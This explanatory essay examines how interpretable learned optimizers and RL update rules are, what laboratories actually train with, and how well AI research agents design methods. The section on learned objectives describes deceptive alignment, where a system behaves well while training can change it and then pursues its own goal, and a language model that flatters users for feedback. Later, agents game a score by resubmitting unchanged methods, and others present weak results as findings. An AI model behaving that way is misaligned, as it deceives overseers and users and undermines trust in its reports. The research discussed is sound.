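Several groups have tried to work out what learned update rules do, though few of these rules have been studied as much as the Sokoban network. The results are relevant to both parts of Byrnes's "Outer As Lead Designer" criterion, authorship and readability.

### Three kinds of opacity

People may call a learning rule opaque because they don't know what it computes, why that computation leads to learning, or where it will fail. For gradient descent on the toy problem from the first section, a little algebra is enough to work out all three. Each step multiplies w by 1 − αa, so gradient descent converges when this factor is between −1 and 1 and diverges when αa is greater than 2.

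For rules that train real networks, a formula may show what the rule computes but not when or why it works. Lion fits on three lines, so it is easy to see what it computes. Chen and colleagues expect it to have no advantage when each training step uses few examples, but nobody could tell that from the three lines. Real and colleagues could read some of their evolved learning-rate code but didn't know why it helped.

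People can also learn where a rule fails without being able to read it. Nobody can interpret VeLO's weights by reading them, but tests revealed that it has trouble with large models. However, tests only reveal failures in situations that somebody thought to try.

### Dissecting learned optimizers

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, asked whether learned optimizers combine known techniques or do something new. They trained recurrent networks as optimizers for four small tasks:

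- solving random linear regression problems
- finding the lowest point of a curved valley
- separating two crescent-shaped groups of points with a small network
- recognising handwritten digits with a network of 82,250 weights

The optimizer received only the slope g and ran separately for each weight. On all four tasks, the best learned optimizer had a lower average loss over a training run than momentum, Adam and RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam), even though the researchers had tuned each by trying 2,500 random settings.

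We can write such an optimizer as

h ← F(h, g)

w ← w + c · h

where h is its memory, F is the recurrent network and c is a fixed list of weights that turns the memory into a change to w. To see what the optimizer is doing at a given moment, Maheswaranathan and colleagues froze h, fed in many different slopes and plotted the resulting changes to w. This reduces a complicated network to one curve, and familiar techniques have recognisable curves:

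| Technique | Curve |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A straight line, with the learning rate as its steepness |
| Gradient clipping | A line that flattens out for very large slopes |
| Momentum | A line that moves up or down depending on recent slopes |
| RMSProp | A line that gets steeper or shallower depending on recent slopes |

They also had to find out how the memory changes over time. For this they looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the slope does. Ordinary momentum with h ← 0.9h + g has a fixed point at h = 0 when the slope is zero, and h shrinks towards it by a tenth at every step. For a learned optimizer, a computer can find fixed points by minimising the difference between h and F(h, g). Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, which splits into independent parts that each follow

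v ← βv + αg + constant

This is momentum, with β setting how long the memory lasts. In the optimizer for the curved valley, one part dominated, so the network was very close to textbook momentum. In some learned optimizers, β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and these performed no better than tuned momentum.

The curves also flattened for large slopes. This is a soft form of gradient clipping, which keeps a single huge slope from moving a weight too far. The optimizer for the curved valley used this part of its curve fairly often, but the one for linear regression rarely did because its slopes were seldom large enough.

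For linear regression and digit recognition, the optimizers also learned a learning-rate schedule. Their memory started some distance from the fixed point and drifted towards it even when the slope was zero. The drift didn't move the weights directly, but it changed the steepness of the curve, which adjusted the learning rate as training went on. Such an optimizer could fail on a long training run, because a schedule learned from short runs may lower the learning rate much too early.

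The main candidate for a new mechanism was how the optimizers adapted to large slopes. With ordinary momentum, a constant slope of g brings the optimizer's memory, h, to a fixed point at h = 10g. The curve of update against slope is equally steep at all of these points, so the learning rate is the same. In the learned optimizers, the fixed points formed an S shape, and the curve became shallower towards both ends. Several large slopes in a row therefore pushed the memory into a region with a lower learning rate. RMSProp also lowers the learning rate after large slopes, but it does this by averaging squared slopes.

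The optimizer for digit recognition also used different learning rates for different layers, although its inputs didn't include which layer a weight belonged to. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that it distinguished the layers by the typical size of their slopes, but note that their evidence is only a correlation.

The researchers said they lacked a complete picture of how these mechanisms work together. They suggest extracting a simpler optimizer as future work. A stronger test would be to write an optimizer by hand using only the mechanisms they found and check whether it performs as well as the network. They also studied only tiny tasks, with one optimizer per task. VeLO, which generates a separate small network for each weight matrix, would be much harder to reduce to a few curves.

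### Discovered Policy Optimisation

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, did manage to replace a learned network with a formula. They studied LPO, the learned penalty that limits how much PPO changes a policy. As before, r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is how much better the action turned out than expected. The agent maximises

rA − f(r, A)

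averaged over its recent actions. The outer loop chose the penalty f, using evolution strategies and scoring each candidate by how well agents performed at the end of training.

Lu and colleagues designed the network so that every penalty it could represent met the conditions of a theory called mirror learning. The penalty must never be negative, and its value and slope must both be zero at r = 1. The theory guarantees that, with any such penalty, the agent's policy never gets worse and eventually becomes optimal. The proof assumes that the agent solves each maximisation exactly, but a real agent takes a few gradient steps on limited data, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

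The researchers trained LPO on the simulated robot Ant, starting from a penalty close to PPO's. The network's eight inputs were all simple functions of r and A, so they could draw the entire rule as a two-dimensional map. They left out other inputs, such as training progress, partly because these would have made the rule harder to analyse.

On this map they saw two consistent differences from PPO. For good actions, PPO stops pushing the probability up at a fixed limit, while LPO reduces the push gradually and restrains it most for actions that seem extremely good, whose extreme values of A may come from errors in the agent's estimates. For bad actions, PPO stops pushing the probability down at a fixed limit, while LPO pushes it back up if it falls too far, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally. Researchers had already described this second feature and called it rollback.

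Lu and colleagues wrote both features into a formula and named the result Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO:

if A ≥ 0: f = max[0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2)]

if A < 0: f = max[0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r/0.6)]

The tanh function is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. The penalty is therefore tiny for small changes and grows as the policy moves further in the direction that A favours.

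Suppose a first action has A = 1 and a second has A = 3. At r = 1, the objective rises three times as fast with the probability of the second action. Once both probabilities have doubled, the slopes are 0.79 for the first action and 0.54 for the second, so the formula now pushes the second action's probability up less strongly, although that action looked better. For a bad action with A = −1, the formula starts to push the probability back up when it has fallen to about 56% of its old value. For A = −2, this happens at about 70%.

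DPO matched LPO and beat PPO on most of eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per method and no retuning. Lu and colleagues also report gains over PPO on simplified Atari games. Since the formula performed as well as the network, the two features probably account for most of what made LPO useful. The map also showed sharp spikes near r = 1. Adding these to the formula didn't help, and Lu and colleagues think they came from how the network represents the rule.

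This largely settles what LPO computes, but it's less clear why it works. On Ant, agents trained with LPO or DPO kept choosing their actions more randomly than those trained with PPO, which may have helped them explore. The comparison doesn't establish that this randomness caused the better scores.

Readers also can't tell from the formula where DPO will fail. For example, they couldn't detect overfitting to details of the surrounding code. Lu and colleagues warn that their method could overfit in this way because they built LPO on a version of PPO designed to run quickly rather than to learn from little experience.

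People contributed a lot to this result. In a separate experiment, the outer loop learned the penalty from scratch on five environments. The resulting rule had a limit like PPO's, but only for bad actions, and it did much worse than LPO.

### What DiscoRL's predictions contain

DiscoRL's rule has many more inputs than LPO's and has memory, so nobody can draw it as a map. Oh and colleagues instead studied y and z, the agent's predictions without a fixed meaning. They found that these predictions contain information about events moderately far in the future, including large rewards and the entropy of the agent's later policy (how random its choice of actions will be). A conventional value function does not estimate this entropy separately.

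In the *Nature* paper, researchers also tested whether the rule bootstraps. When they altered the predictions for later states, the targets for earlier ones changed too, which showed that it does. Performance dropped substantially when they stopped the rule from using its predictions in this way. Nobody had written a formula telling it to bootstrap y and z, though people had made this possible by giving the meta-network the predictions for later states. As with the learned optimizers, the clearest finding was a mechanism that researchers already knew.

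Most of DiscoRL's rule remains unexplained. The analysis shows some of what the predictions contain and that the rule uses them, but not how the rule turns rewards and predictions into a target for the policy, which determines what the agent will do more often. Luo's experiments showed that the lifetime memory adapts to the size of the rewards, but not how. No one has found a simple formula that approximates DiscoRL's rule, as DPO does for the learned rule it was derived from.

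DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, and Oh and colleagues say they made the whole discovery process deterministic so that a run can be reproduced in full. Even with this access, researchers may be unable to say what most of the numbers in the rule are for.

Learned rules may also have no simple explanation. In a commentary on DiscoRL in *Nature*, Joel Lehman (2025) points out that a meta-gradient produces a rule through many small improvements, each based on measured performance, without anything like insight. A human designer can usually say why a term is in a formula, even if the reason turns out to be wrong, but nobody chose DiscoRL's individual weights for a reason, so researchers have to work out afterwards what purpose, if any, each one serves.

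### Why formulas are hard to extract

Lu and colleagues found their formula by looking at plots. Symbolic distillation automates this by evolving formulas until one closely reproduces the network's outputs. Goldie and colleagues found that symbolic distillation becomes impractical for rules with memory or many inputs.

A formula has no memory, so one that replaces a recurrent network must take the network's past inputs as separate variables. Earlier researchers did this for an optimizer with one input, using a window of 20 steps. With the same window, LPG's 19 inputs would require 380 variables and OPEN's 20 inputs would require 400. Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt this for either rule, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

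Distillation also worked poorly on rules without memory. The simple optimizer has only eight inputs, but one of the formulas distilled from it produced invalid numbers in new environments.

Even a close imitation can behave very differently from the original, because a training run applies the rule thousands of times. In the toy problem with a = 1, learning rates of 1.99 and 2.01 give nearly identical updates, so a distillation program that compares only individual outputs would measure hardly any difference between them. But after 1,000 steps, the first has shrunk w to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value, and the second has made it about 21,000 times larger.

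The learned formulas aren't necessarily easy to understand either. Goldie and colleagues subjectively rated their interpretability as medium, because they tend to contain many fitted constants that make it hard to see what the formula does. The software also had an option to balance accuracy against simplicity, but the most accurate formulas consistently trained better agents.

Researchers rated language-model proposals as more interpretable, partly because the model explains its code in plain words. But the model writes this explanation before anyone has tested the code, so the explanation can be wrong about what makes the algorithm work. For example, the code for VAD-CFR made the purpose of volatility tracking clear, but the tracking hardly helped outside the training games.

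LPO was much easier to analyze because it has no memory and depends on only two underlying quantities. Researchers who want a readable rule can choose a similarly restricted search space, but this gives the outer loop much less freedom to find something unexpected.

### Is opacity a sign of who did the design?

On this evidence, opacity is a poor sign that an outer loop has done the main design work, though Byrnes uses it as one. A network with random weights is as hard to interpret as a trained optimizer, even though no search designed it. Some of the optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed looked just as opaque but turned out to use momentum, which Boris Polyak had published in 1964.

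A search can also design much of a readable rule, as it did with Lion. Lu and colleagues' analysis made LPO mostly readable, but it didn't change how much of LPO the outer loop had designed.

Opacity also depends on who is looking. Byrnes says he learns nothing from the matrices of a trained image classifier, but he jokingly makes an exception for Chris Olah, a researcher known for working out what goes on inside such networks.

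The criterion is more useful as a test of what the builders know. Byrnes wrote the essay in response to the idea that people might build an AGI without knowing how it learns. If that's the worry, whether anyone can explain the system after a serious attempt matters more than who deserves credit for the design. By that standard, the small learned optimizers from 2020 are only partly opaque and LPO is hardly opaque at all, but DiscoRL is still largely opaque.

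### Objectives that nobody chose

A system could be especially dangerous if it pursued an objective that its builders hadn't chosen and couldn't detect. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe how training might produce such a system. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through options, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search through options. They call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

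Training selects for good scores, which doesn't guarantee that the network's own objective is the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, where every door in training is red. An agent that had learned to reach red things would score just as well. If it were then put somewhere with blue doors and other red objects, it would skilfully go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its builders want for as long as training could still change it, then pursues its own objective.

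They argue that varied tasks make mesa-optimizers more likely, and give a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of selection across N tasks, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Building a general search procedure into the network uses up f(x) of those bits, but the procedure then adds x bits on whichever task comes up. The total for each task is

(P − f(x))/N + x

With 1,000 bits and ten tasks, a network without the procedure gets 100 bits per task. If the procedure uses 500 of those bits and adds 20 to each task, each task gets only 70, so the network does better without it. With 100 tasks, each task gets 10 bits without the procedure and 25 with it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

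Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory and a wide range of possible computations to make mesa-optimizers more likely. Varied tasks and memory also helped Kirsch's transformers become general learners. So developers who want a network that can learn anything in context may have to create the conditions that worry Hubinger and colleagues.

The concern applies to some learned rules more than others. Hubinger and colleagues set aside meta-learned optimizers because optimizing is the task people gave them. It is also hard to see how Celo2's network could pursue goals in the world, since it has a few hundred weights and processes one weight's statistics at a time. Hubinger and colleagues thought that, of existing work, research like RL², where the trained network is itself the learner, came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. By the same reasoning, language models that learn in context are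 more relevant than any of the learned optimizers.

Rules like DiscoRL set the targets that shape an agent's behaviour, but nobody has written down what those targets favour. The outer loop selected them because they led to high rewards in the discovery environments. In a very different environment, they might steer an agent towards something that accompanied reward during discovery but no longer does, although published tests haven't shown this specific failure. LPO has some protection against it because, under the assumptions of the proof, every penalty in its search space keeps reward as the objective. People can therefore limit some failures by choosing the search space, even when they can't interpret the learned rule.

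Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it was unknown whether future ones would. They also noted that there is no precise general definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. For example, the Sokoban network clearly makes plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal estimate of how good a plan is, so it may not count as an optimizer.

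Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as one of their main illustrations: it selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people choose not to have children. They call this an evocative analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close examination. Quintin Pope rejects a stronger use of the same analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that for AI abilities to leap ahead as human abilities did, developers would have to deliberately build an inner optimizer whose objective didn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

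RL² is designed to produce an inner learner, but its trials are short and that learner has nothing like that advantage over the outer loop. Pope's reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that current meta-learning will repeat the human leap. It doesn't answer the whole concern, because the agent that looks for red things has the wrong objective without any sudden jump in ability.

Writing the learning algorithm by hand wouldn't remove the problem either. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems, in which the system's own objective differs from the training objective, whether people or a search designed the learner. He says he has no idea which would be safer. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay that describes itself as intuitive speculation, also questions whether writing a beautiful algorithm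 for intelligence would ensure safety. Gradient descent can be written in one line, but people still can't interpret most of what it produces in a large network.

The objective that people write down can also be wrong. Lehman notes that designing reliable rewards for complex real-world tasks is still unsolved, and that current meta-learning methods can't address it. His example is a language model that flatters its users because flattery earns good feedback. Even a learning rule that people fully understood would teach the model to flatter if it used that reward.

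## Which algorithms laboratories use, and who designs them

The laboratories that describe their learning rules use formulas that people wrote. Their choice is useful evidence about learned rules, which have mostly succeeded on small models and games, because a laboratory about to spend millions of dollars on one training run has a strong reason to use the best rule it knows.

### Optimizers in recent training runs

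The most detailed recent reports come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights. Moonshot AI describes its trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026), and third-party notes titled *Kimi K3* name the optimizer. DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and Xiaomi published *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

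| Model | Main optimizer | What people added to Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | MuonClip | A step that prevents unstable training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Muon | More rounds of orthogonalization, with new constants at the end |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Head-wise Muon | Separate updates for each attention head (one of a transformer's parallel attention units) |
| Kimi K3 | Per-Head Muon | Separate updates for each attention head |
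| MiMo-V2.6 | AdamW, later Muown | Control over the size of each row of a weight matrix |

DeepSeek's change shows how detailed this work can be. The formula that Muon and Celo2 apply five times leaves the strengths of different directions only roughly equal. DeepSeek-V4 applies it eight times, then switches to

x ← 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

for two more rounds. A direction with a strength of 0.7 goes to 0.970 and then to 1.0004, so all directions end up almost exactly equal.

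Keller Jordan, who designed Muon, wrote that he found the older constants, 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, with an ad hoc gradient-based search. He had already decided to orthogonalize the updates and to do it with a formula of this form, so the search only tuned three numbers, which is the lowest grade of contribution.

Xiaomi's switch of optimizers was ordinary engineering. Its team pre-trained the models with AdamW, then noticed in preliminary reinforcement learning experiments that AdamW became less efficient with larger batches. Research suggested that Muon handles large batches better, so they changed to Muown before the main reinforcement learning run. Other researchers had warned that such a switch can harm a model, but the team saw no sudden rise in the loss.

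A learned rule would be easy to try in these set-ups. Moudgil and colleagues packaged Celo2 so that replacing an existing optimizer takes one line of code. But they acknowledge that laboratories have made little practical use of learned optimizers. The largest model in their tests had 1.3 billion parameters, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro has almost 800 times as many (though it uses only 42 billion of them for any one token). Since Celo2's rule had no clear advantage over Muon's running average even on small models, a laboratory that adopted it would take a considerable risk for little expected gain.

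### Reinforcement learning rules

After pre-training, laboratories use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as programming. Xiaomi's rule has the model attempt each task 16 times. Leaving out the averaging, each token adds this to the loss:

−r × M × A × log π(token)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the token, and M can exclude the token from training. The factor r corrects for the answer coming from a slightly older version of the model. The advantage A reflects how good this attempt was compared with the others.

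In the simplest version, the advantage A is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, so Xiaomi drops such groups. Xiaomi also uses AI graders that compare attempts in more detail than pass or fail. They account for 12.7% of the cost of this stage for the larger model.

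Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a related rule that, following PPO, limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Neither company's rule has components like DiscoRL's y and z, whose meanings came from a search.

The cost of these runs makes it hard to search for a better rule at full scale. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so the 60 runs in the earlier example of a slow outer loop would cost $156 million. Searching with smaller models would be cheaper (the same stage cost $0.9 million for MiMo-V2.6-Flash), but the rule would then have to work at a scale where nobody had tested it.

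### What the published reports leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less about how they train their leading models. Any of them could be using a learned rule, and a company that gained a big advantage from one would have a reason to keep it secret. Google is perhaps the most likely to be using one, since its researchers developed VeLO and DiscoRL, but there is no public sign that it trains its language models with either.

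In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

Reports that name an optimizer also tend to give little detail about how the team set its learning rate and other constants. Automated tuning of these constants may be common, but that would hardly affect the dispute, because Byrnes already agrees that searches are good at tuning them.

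### Searches that reached production

Lion is the clearest case of an algorithm found by automated search that a company uses for training. The researchers who found it reported that Google had adopted it to train the model that predicts clicks on search adverts. Google doesn't seem to have published the size of the gain from using it.

AlphaEvolve, the system that also produced VAD-CFR, has had more measurable effects. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported these changes to Google's computing systems:

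| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster, which shortened training by 1% |
| Code for the attention step in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |

A gain of 0.7% is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but none of these changes is a new learning algorithm. Faster matrix multiplication should let a training run produce the same weights, apart from rounding, in less time, whereas replacing Adam with Lion would change the weights.

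The gain for Gemini is small because the improved code accounted for little of the training time. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% means the original code had taken up roughly a twentieth of the total.

These problems suit an outer loop very well because a computer can time a piece of code in seconds and check whether its output is right. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore compatible with Byrnes's view that automated design works best when each trial takes little computation. These successes also help outer loops, since faster code allows more trials on the same budget.

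### Where past efficiency gains came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this reduction to particular inventions.

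Researchers trained small models with and without various improvements, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The product of the separate reductions is 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

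Most of the missing factor may come from scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more computation to reach. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these savings:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Changing from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Choosing a better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
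| Other improvements they could account for | 2.6 |

The total is about 3,400-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. The figure of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond their largest transformer, which had only 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had attributed a factor of only about seven to the transformer, or 20% of the gains on a logarithmic scale.

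People designed the transformer. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, they also found a better balance between model size and training data by training more than 400 models and fitting curves to the results. An automated search could have done much of the work in that study, since it mostly involved setting one ratio.

One smaller improvement does owe something to automated search. Many modern transformers, including DeepSeek-V4, use a component called SwiGLU, which contains the function

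swish(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Google researchers found the activation function Swish in 2017 with an automated search, although others had already proposed the same formula. Noam Shazeer later combined it with the gated linear unit, an older human design, to make SwiGLU. Gundlach and colleagues found that changes to the activation function saved little compute.

Automated search contributed very little to the gains that anyone has traced, partly because laboratories relied mainly on human researchers in those years. The record therefore can't show what a serious investment in outer loops would have achieved. It also covers only the computation needed for pre-training, and leaves out reinforcement learning and most progress after 2023.

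The results on scale suggest a more lasting difficulty for meta-learning. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments and still be a big improvement at large scale. An outer loop that scores its candidates on tiny models could therefore discard an invention as important as the transformer. People can make the same mistake, but they can also keep working on an idea because they have reason to expect it to scale.

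### Agents that do research

Another way to automate design is to use an agent built on a language model, which can read papers, write and run code, look at the results and decide what to try next. The outer loop that trained VeLO received only losses, whereas an agent can also read an error message, notice that the loss jumped at step 3,000 and test whether the learning rate was too high. This is much closer to the ordinary engineering that Byrnes expected programmers to do.

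An agent that designed a new learning algorithm would probably write readable code with an explanation, as o3-mini did. The algorithm could therefore fail his "Outer As Lead Designer" criterion even if people had designed none of it.

AI companies claim that agents already help with their research, as OpenAI does in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Outsiders can't tell from these claims how much of the work was designing learning algorithms and how much was other work, such as running experiments or fixing code.

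Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide more detailed evidence, partly from inside Anthropic. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of ten bad habits, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each habit, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a shared literature survey. Each agent then repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents could read each other's results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluators rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

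The best methods reduced all ten habits, including on a test the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

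The agents' designs also stayed close to published work. Nearly all of their methods against sycophancy (98%) trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself, which extends a known technique. Nearly all of those against power seeking (95%) used a standard approach, training the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In a single test, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. So the agents seem to get much of their information from earlier human research, as o3-mini did.

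The agents could be more original when required to be. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could only use methods another language model rated as novel. These two agents' winning methods got higher novelty ratings than the human ideas and scored at least as well as the usual ones. In broader tests of behaviour, one of these methods did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

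Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on using the model. One of the papers concerned TabPFN, a transformer that learns from new tables of data in context and is therefore a product of meta-learning. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

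The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

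Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Stronger models than these existed by October 2026, so newer agents may do better.

The two studies are consistent if agents, like other outer loops, do best when they get frequent and reliable scores. Some work on learning algorithms provides such scores. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small GPT-2-style model and reportedly beat the human baseline. Muon first became known through contests to speed up this kind of training, so an agent might plausibly find the next improvement as large as Muon.

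Slow feedback remains a problem for agents too. Chen and colleagues point out that 30-minute runs let their agents try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only after the trained model has worked for days. They suggest training another model to predict whether an idea will work, so that agents can run long experiments only on the most promising ones.
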